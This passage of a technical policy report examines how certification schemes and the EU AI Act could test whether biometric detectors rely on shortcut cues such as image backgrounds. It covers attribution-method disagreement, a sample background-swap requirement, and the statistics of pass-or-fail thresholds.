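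Detectors of rare attacks are harder to test in this way. If one login attempt in 10,000 is a fake, a random sample of 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of containing any. A detector that accepted everybody would be right 99.99% of the time. The auditor therefore has to add fakes, and no statistical definition of the domain can specify what attackers will try. The definition may also include the irrelevant cue. If the domain is a single entrance with a grey wall, a test there can't show how the detector would behave in front of another wall.

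Schweighofer and colleagues report common faults from audits, including data leakage, poorly defined application domains, neglected biases and missing checks for changes in the data over time. Data leakage means that information from the test data gets into the development of the model. One form, having the same people in the training and test data, inflated the results for predicting gender from the iris. An auditor can find this fault by comparing lists of people, without examining the model. A speaker at the October 2021 workshop had already reported that the catalogue revealed problems with data bias and private data in an app for skin lesions. The catalogue then covered only low-risk applications trained on labelled examples.

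Certification under the catalogue is now a commercial service. The press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises independent testing and certification by TRUSTIFAI, TÜV Austria's joint venture, while the legal requirements are still developing. The German TÜV organisations plan to begin regular operation of a joint programme in 2027. According to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, companies can choose among three certifications. One checks central quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. Another uses documents and visits to examine the risks of a specific use and how the provider limits them. The programme's three pilot partners include the Baden-Württemberg state police.

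### BSI's criteria and its doubts about explanations

BSI has published several sets of criteria since it created its centre for artificial intelligence in 2019. The first, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, covers explainability and bias among other subjects. The catalogue warns that an audit report doesn't by itself establish that these aspects are adequate for a particular application, so customers have to read the report and assess their own risk. A bank that buys a face verification service would still have to decide whether any evidence about backgrounds is good enough for its customers' phones.

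Another BSI catalogue defines ten quality criteria for training data, including representativeness and diversity, and connects them with 143 metrics and methods, as heise online's *Data quality* reports. Developers should record as many relevant characteristics of the target population as possible, and detect and reduce systematic imbalances. A developer who recorded the wall colour for every photograph would find the imbalance in the live-face example. But finding an imbalance in the data doesn't show that the model uses it. The classifier for dogs tested by Bolaños and colleagues did not rely on the ticking clocks in its training recordings.

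In July 2026 BSI published a draft of a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), for consultation until 31 August. According to usd's *A5* (2026), a notice from a security consultancy, the first criteria form a baseline module that doesn't depend on the technology or the application. The audit method follows ISAE 3000, an international standard under which an auditor examines a subject against stated criteria and gives a conclusion with a defined level of assurance. Because the baseline has to cover both chatbots and face detectors, it is unlikely to include detailed rules on image backgrounds. A requirement for feature checks would fit better in a later module for biometrics or computer vision.

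BSI has also criticised one way to meet such a requirement, the use of explanations calculated after training, such as heatmaps. Its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a 2025 white paper on these methods in an adversarial context. BSI accepts that they help researchers and developers, but it considers their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures questionable. It wants experts on standards committees for the AI Act to know about the problems.

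The proposal for feature checks named no method, so this doesn't contradict it, but it does narrow the ways to carry it out. The doubts are consistent with Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's finding that an audited company can supply misleading explanations without changing how its model behaves. That objection has less force against interventions, in which an assessor changes the background and runs the model again, because they don't depend on the company's explanation.

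### Standards on explanations and robustness

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 specification on explainability, describes methods for explaining a model and gives guidance on which methods suit which purposes. An assessor could use it to choose a method for a feature check, but it doesn't set a limit on how much a product may rely on the background.

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a defined region. For example, an assessor might try to prove that changing the brightness of a wall in one photograph, within a certain range, never alters the network's answer. The proof would cover every change in that range, which testing a sample of changes cannot do, but it would apply only to that photograph and that kind of change.

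Part 2 includes relevance, a property that concerns how much individual inputs contribute to the output. This is the closest that the ISO documents discussed here come to a feature check. The standard provides a way to assess relevance, but others must decide which inputs should matter and which products need the assessment.

In Germany, *DIN SPEC 92006:2026-02 Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) now sets requirements for AI testing tools, which presumably include software that draws heatmaps. The quality of such software matters because, in the planted-cue experiments, several heatmap methods marked a tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it.

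### Which biometric products the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and places most of its technical duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Its biometric entries cover emotion recognition, sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, and remote identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by face.

The first entry excludes verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so unlocking a phone by face or logging in to a bank by voice normally falls outside it. The entry on migration and border control also excludes the verification of travel documents, which probably leaves out many morph detectors. The Act's high-risk duties therefore don't apply to many of the products for which the workshop speaker proposed feature checks.

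Some related products may still be covered. A voice detector that police use to decide whether a recording is genuine could be a high-risk system, because Annex III includes tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. Software that infers gender from the iris could count as sorting people by a protected characteristic. According to Digital Magazin's *KI-Sicherheitsaudits*, providers first decide whether their own system is high-risk, and authorities can review that decision later.

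### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and to take account of the setting in which the system will operate. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who did this carefully would write that the photographs are meant to show differences between live skin and fakes, and might then notice that they also show the walls in the background.

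Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination for possible biases. *Compliance of AI Systems* (Schöning and Kruse, 2025) illustrates this with software that assigns work to employees. The manufacturer has to examine whether the composition of the data could affect people's health or safety or promote prejudice. This is preferably done before training, because a fault found afterwards may mean developing the system again. Whether a grey wall counts as such a bias depends on how it affects people. If one group of customers takes photographs in front of white walls more often, the detector would reject that group more often, and the provision could apply. It would be harder to apply the provision to a wall cue that affected all groups equally, though the rules on representative data might still cover it.

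Schöning and Kruse sort explanation methods by whether they examine the data before training, the model and its training results, or the decisions made in use. They warn that people using the second group of methods, which change the inputs and observe the effect, may mistake correlation for causation. This can happen when several properties change together, as when a new background also brings new lighting and a visible seam. With a suitable control, though, changing the input is the best available way to distinguish causation from correlation.

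Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system. A heatmap beside each decision might help to meet this requirement even if nobody had tested whether the heatmap could reveal a shortcut. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues shows that such a display may do little to protect the people who use it.

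Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Robustness includes resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings, and the cybersecurity provisions cover inputs designed to cause a mistake. A detector that a dark cloth can fool would be hard to defend under this article. But a provider could try to use error rates alone to demonstrate compliance, and the article doesn't specify which backgrounds the tests should include.

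Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, contains the most direct reference to what a model uses. Providers have to describe the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A parameter in a simple scoring formula might be a person's age or income, and its relevance might be its weight, but in a neural network the word could refer to millions of internal weights that have no meaning individually. An assessor could read the phrase as a request for evidence of which features matter, but a provider could also respond with a general description of the design.

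### Who checks, and with what access

Under Article 43, providers of most systems in Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Providers of biometric systems can do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved.

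The notified body can require further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It could therefore ask for a background swap without any new law. Under Annex VII, it gets access to the trained model only on a reasoned request, after it has tried other reasonable means and found them insufficient. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM need access to the network's internals, while occlusion and background swaps need only its outputs. The notified body can therefore use occlusion and background swaps first, and these are also the tests that the evidence supports best.

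A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Retraining on similar data might not count as such a modification, although Caraker and colleagues argue that retraining can reverse the importance ranking of two features that carry nearly the same information.

### The timetable and the harmonised standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the rest from 2 August 2027, according to a paper of the German Bundestag, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

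The delay gives the committees at CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, more time to write the harmonised standards the Commission requested. In September 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues described this work as very complex and still under way, and wrote that no detailed scheme for conformity assessment existed yet. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* reports that EN 18286:2026 appeared in summer 2026. This standard covers the provider's quality management system, which is the set of procedures a company uses to control its development and testing. It can require a company to have a testing procedure, but choosing the tests for a face detector is outside its scope.

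Two other projects in the CEN-CENELEC programme matter more for feature checks. One covers accuracy and robustness in general, and the other covers methods for evaluating computer vision systems. Rules on backgrounds, compression and image size would fit best in the second, since it can address properties specific to images. If these standards cover only error rates, a provider of a biometric system could follow them, choose self-assessment and never examine which features the model uses.

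### A rule about the data from medical devices

Medical device regulators have addressed the same problem through the data. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One requires training and test data to be independent, and lists "patient, data acquisition, and site factors" as sources of dependence that developers should consider.

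This quite precisely describes the fault that DeGrave and colleagues found in COVID-19 detectors, which did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The principle doesn't require developers to find out what the model has learned. It is also guidance, so a regulator can't reject a device just because its developer ignored it.

For biometrics, the corresponding factors would include the person, the camera, the room and the software that saved the file. A test set that shared none of these with the training data would be more informative than a random split of one collection, but it would not cover everything a model learned in earlier training. For example, a developer could use entirely different cameras and rooms for training and testing and still build the product on a base model such as CLIP, which had already learned to read text in images.

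## Whether a feature check can be written as a pass-or-fail requirement

To add a feature check to a certification scheme, a standards committee would have to write it so that different laboratories reach the same verdict on the same product. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* asks for tests of AI models that are standardised, repeatable and comparable. For a pass-or-fail test, this comes down to five criteria:

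- a defined property, so that everyone knows what the product must or must not do
- a repeatable procedure that gives the same result when the same laboratory runs it again
- agreement between laboratories that test the same product independently
- a threshold that the scheme sets before the test
- a known error rate, meaning how often the test rejects sound products and passes faulty ones.

The first criterion rules out some wordings. Schweighofer and colleagues write that current methods can't establish that a model uses the "correct" features, although they may reveal "incorrect" ones such as watermarks. A laboratory therefore couldn't verify the requirement "the detector uses the face", but it could verify that errors rise by no more than a stated amount when the wall behind the face changes.

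| Criterion | Looking at heatmaps | Relevance share | Changing a named cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined property | No, "plausible" depends on the viewer | Only for a fixed method, mask and reference | Yes, the change in errors |
| Repeatable procedure | Doubtful | Yes, with fixed software and settings | Yes, with fixed images and editing |
| Agreement between laboratories | Unlikely without a common rule | Only with identical settings | Likely on shared images, less so on each laboratory's own |
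| Threshold | None | Possible, but no evidence ties a value to a fault | Possible, in errors that a buyer can interpret |
| Known error rate | Poor results with planted cues | Unknown for shortcuts | Sampling error is calculable, missed cues are not |

Looking at heatmaps can still help a developer find faults, but it encourages too much confidence in the model. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues met developers who trusted an object recognition model because a heatmap highlighted the centre of the object.

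Interventions may not meet every criterion either. Small differences in editing can change the result, as with trimming silence, so a requirement would have to specify the editing in detail.

### How far attribution methods disagree

A committee that wanted to limit the relevance share would first have to choose an attribution method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 24 of 25 practitioners thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared directly. They looked instead at whether two methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. The paper defines six measures of agreement based on these criteria.

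For an ImageNet network, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also hides parts of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.90 over segments of the picture, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. The two comparisons differed in both methods and units, so they can't show which caused the contrast. Adding up the scores of the pixels in a face, as a relevance share does, might remove much of the disagreement.

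Evidence from chest X-rays suggests that it doesn't remove enough. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from three sites in the United States and Vietnam. They measured enrichment, which is the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. It equals 1 if the attribution is spread evenly.

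With DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well on which decisions had high enrichment (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME's correlations with them were only 0.06 to 0.45. With a vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM's correlations with them were only 0.08 to 0.22. A committee that chose its method by looking for agreement would have excluded LIME for DenseNet-121 and Grad-CAM for the vision transformer.

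A threshold would also have been hard to set. When DenseNet-121 reported a finding, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67, whether the finding was right or wrong. Fewer than 3% of its findings had an enrichment below 1, so a rule requiring enrichment above 1 would have accepted nearly all of them, although 47% to 64% were wrong, depending on the site.

The relationship also changed direction. At the training hospital, among decisions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Vietnam high enrichment went with correct findings. Chapagai and colleagues studied whether heatmaps identify individual errors, not whether a model relies on a shortcut. Their results count against using a high relevance share as a mark of quality but don't measure how often the share would reveal a shortcut.

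Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, gives an example in which the verdict depends on the attribution method. The study asked whether heatmaps mark cancers equally well in dense and non-dense breasts. Apart from a small correction that keeps it finite, the score is

score = log₂(attribution per pixel inside the lesion / attribution per pixel outside it)

An even spread of attribution scores 0 whatever the lesion's size. The same formula works for a face. If the inner face covers 30% of a picture and receives 60% of the attribution, the ratio is (0.6/0.3) / (0.4/0.7) = 3.5, and the score is 1.8.

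Jaheen treated the two groups as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay between −0.5 and +0.5. After adjustment for the type of lesion and similar factors, the difference was −0.15 with Grad-CAM, +0.10 with integrated gradients and −0.56 with occlusion. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients met the condition and occlusion did not, although the classifiers and images were the same. When the statistical model allowed the adjustment to vary between methods, all three differences were about −0.2 and none was significant. Retraining with new random seeds changed the Grad-CAM result about as much as switching to another network design. A pass-or-fail requirement would therefore have to specify the attribution method and the statistical analysis, and it would apply only to the trained version that the laboratory tested.

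*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure different effects, and less because some are worse than others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, here called the face and the wall. Suppose both are 1. If both are 0 in the reference, integrated gradients gives each an attribution of ½. If the face is 1 and the wall is 0 in the reference, the face gets 0 and the wall gets 1. Each result is correct for its reference, but two laboratories using these different references would report face shares of 50% and 0%.

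Laboratories could get comparable results by using the same program with the same settings, but this would not make the results valid, because the laboratories would also share the method's errors. They would need to check separately that the program is stable, since one method can give different results for the same model and sample. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) calls this numerical instability and distinguishes it from disagreement between methods. There is also no agreed way to pick the best method, because a method that ranks first on one quality measure often ranks last on another, according to research cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

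### An illustrative requirement

Interventions are easier to turn into a rule. The following draft rule for a face presentation attack detector is an illustration with invented limits and doesn't come from any standard.

1. The laboratory tests every cue on the scheme's list: the background, JPEG compression, image size, and the pin or stand that holds a fake.
2. Before the test, the manufacturer may justify the use of a listed cue in writing, and the assessor accepts or rejects the reasons.
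3. The laboratory uses its own photographs of 1,000 live people and 1,000 fakes, and does not release them.
4. For the background test, the laboratory cuts out each person or fake and makes two pictures. The control picture has an empty photograph of the original wall as its background. The swapped picture has one of 50 other backgrounds of similar brightness, chosen at random.
5. At the product's own threshold, the error rate may rise by at most 2 percentage points from the control pictures to the swapped ones.
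6. The total error rate on the swapped pictures may not exceed 6%.

The scheme includes a control picture because pasting can itself cause errors. The backgrounds have similar brightness because a detector may use the wall to correct for the lighting. The scheme would need a separate test to decide when that correction is a fault.

The limit on total errors excludes detectors that are poor for other reasons. If a detector makes 300 errors on 2,000 control pictures and 310 on the swapped ones, the swap adds only half a percentage point, but the error rate on the swapped pictures is 15.5%. As with the voice detectors, a small change is little evidence of how well a detector performs.

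The laboratory also needs a way to feed edited files into the product. If the product accepts pictures only from its own camera, the laboratory would have to photograph each person in front of different panels. People move between photographs, so some decisions would change for reasons unrelated to the background.

### When the result is close to the limit

Suppose the detector makes 40 errors on the 2,000 control pictures. The swap causes 80 new errors and removes 20 old ones, leaving 100. The error rate rises from 2% to 5%, or by 3.0 points. Because each swapped picture has its own control, only the pictures where the outcome changed contribute to the difference. With b new errors, c removed errors and n pairs,

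added errors = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the standard error is √(100 − 1.8) / 2,000, or about 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.03 to 3.97 points, so the data only just show that the detector exceeds the limit of 2. A 99% interval would run from 1.7 to 4.3, which includes the limit, so it would not show whether the detector exceeds it.

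Two common complications would widen the interval. Ignoring the pairing and using the formula for two separate samples would give an interval of 1.9 to 4.1. If the 2,000 pairs came from 200 subjects photographed ten times each, results for the same subject would tend to be alike, and a correlation of 0.2 between them would widen the paired interval to about 1.4 to 4.6.

The requirement therefore has to specify what happens when the interval includes the limit. Under a lenient rule, the product passes unless the whole interval is above 2, while a strict rule requires the whole interval to be below 2. The table applies both rules to detectors with the same error rates in a large test and a small one.

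| Pairs | New errors | Removed errors | Added errors, points | 95% interval | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | Fail, narrowly | Fail |
| 500 | 20 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.9 | Pass | Fail |
| 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Pass | Pass |
| 500 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Pass | Fail |

A manufacturer benefits from choosing a small test under the lenient rule, but has a reason to pay for a larger one under the strict rule, because a good detector fails if the test is too small. Jaheen's equivalence test is strict in this sense, and so is the TÜV Austria catalogue, which treats a system as inadequate until the data show otherwise. In an example by Schweighofer and colleagues, a system has to exceed 90% accuracy. At the usual 5% significance level, 94 correct answers out of 100 aren't enough (p = 0.117), but 188 out of 200 are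 (p = 0.032).

The net figure can also hide where the errors are. If all the changes in the first row occurred among the 1,000 fakes, the share of fakes the detector accepts would rise by 6 percentage points after the swap, but the average over all 2,000 pairs would be only 3 points. A real requirement would need separate limits for live people and for each kind of fake, with enough pictures of each.

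A scheme might instead allow no changed decisions at all. If 300 independent swaps change nothing, the upper 95% bound on the rate of changes is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no decisions change, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. One changed decision in 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

This rule is simple, but sound products can easily fail it. If the swap changes a detector's decision in 0.2% of cases, one-fifth of the 1% bound, the detector still has a 45% chance of at least one change in 300 trials. Requiring several tests makes failure more likely. A detector with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all.

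Schweighofer and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests, for example by dividing the 5% significance level by that number. This correction isn't needed to protect buyers if a product must pass every test. A product that breaks one limit must still pass the test for that limit, so its chance of wrongly passing overall is no higher than its chance of passing that test. A correction would only make it harder for sound products to pass.

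These calculations cover only sampling error. They don't show how often the whole procedure would reject a good detector because of a pasting seam, or pass a faulty one because its cue isn't on the list. A planted-cue test across several laboratories could measure both error rates.

### The case for requiring feature checks

The speaker at the October 2021 workshop wanted certification schemes to require feature checks. The best argument for this is that a low error rate applies only to the conditions tested, and an attacker can choose different ones. Under existing biometric standards, the evaluator has to think of an attack such as the dark cloth behind a fake. A required check would ensure that someone tries it.

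The main objection in 2022 was that no method was ready. Berghoff and colleagues concluded that requirements, audit methods and audit tools for AI were not yet sufficiently available. This is still a good objection to a general duty to check "the features" and to any rule based on heatmaps. It is weaker against tests of named cues, which need only the product's outputs, so manufacturers can keep their weights and training data secret. These tests also take little computing, since 2,000 pairs require 4,000 runs per cue. Most of the money would be spent on photographing people and making fakes.

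Manufacturers could tune their products to a published list. This is partly the purpose, because a detector trained on many swapped backgrounds should rely less on the background. But a manufacturer could also remove only the listed cues, and buyers might take the certificate as proof that the detector has no shortcuts. The scheme could publish the kinds of cue but keep the actual backgrounds secret and change them regularly. Manufacturers would then know what their products had to withstand without being able to train on the test pictures.

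Rejecting sound products is harder to avoid. A detector might lose accuracy on the swapped pictures because their seams resemble the edge of a printed photo, which is legitimate evidence of an attack. The control pictures reduce this problem but may not remove it, so the scheme would need to let the manufacturer appeal and have the test repeated with real panels.

### The case for testing only performance

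Someone could argue that the core statistical test in TÜV Austria's catalogue is enough without the further requirements on bias and explainability. Buyers want a detector that works under all the conditions they care about, whichever features it uses. The statistical test requires no list of suspicious cues and no access to the model's internals, and a product can't fail it merely for using an unexpected feature.

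The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues supports this view. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected fluid in the lung tissue in fewer than 1% of the patients who had it, compared with 42% at the training hospital. It still ranked patients well, so the problem was a threshold that didn't suit the new hospital. Measuring error rates at the original threshold would reveal this fault. The researchers recommend that hospitals monitor the model's confidence rather than its heatmaps.

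The phrase "all the conditions they care about" is the weak point. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a factory where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. A system that classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly is 80% accurate on a random sample. A face detector could fail in the same way on photos with a rare background. The tester can catch this by photographing live people and fakes in front of every background and reporting the results for each one.

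At that point the two positions are close. A test that combines every background with both classes is a feature check for the background, even if the report contains only error rates. The remaining disagreement is whether the standard should prescribe the backgrounds or let whoever defines the application domain choose them. A manufacturer could avoid the question by defining that domain narrowly.

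### The case for auditing the developer's search

TÜV Austria's catalogue also contains part of a third approach. It includes a list of common biases, which the company keeps up to date, and requires an investigation of every listed bias that applies to the system, with measurements where possible. A scheme could extend this to shortcuts. The developer would document which cues it looked for, how it looked for them and what it found, and the auditor would repeat a sample of the tests.

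Developers are in the best position to search for cues because they know where the data came from. They can also use methods that are impractical for an outside laboratory, such as Achara and colleagues' OSCAR, which needs labelled training data and two additional models. A developer can run OSCAR without sharing the data, and can search for cues specific to its own collection that no general list would include.

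But developers have little incentive to find a fault that would delay the product. In the audits that Schweighofer and colleagues describe, a typical mistake was to focus on cases that met expectations and overlook those where the model did badly. Some developers had even found systematic weaknesses and ignored them because the average performance seemed sufficient. A long report can also come from many easy searches, and there is no accepted measure of how thorough a search was. The approach therefore works better as a duty to keep records than as a pass-or-fail test.

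Sampling gives only limited protection against false reports. Suppose a developer documents 40 tests and misreports four of them. An auditor who repeats five tests at random has a 43% chance of including at least one of the four, and repeating ten raises the chance to 70%. Repeating all 40 would find every false report, but would still miss a cue that the developer never looked for.
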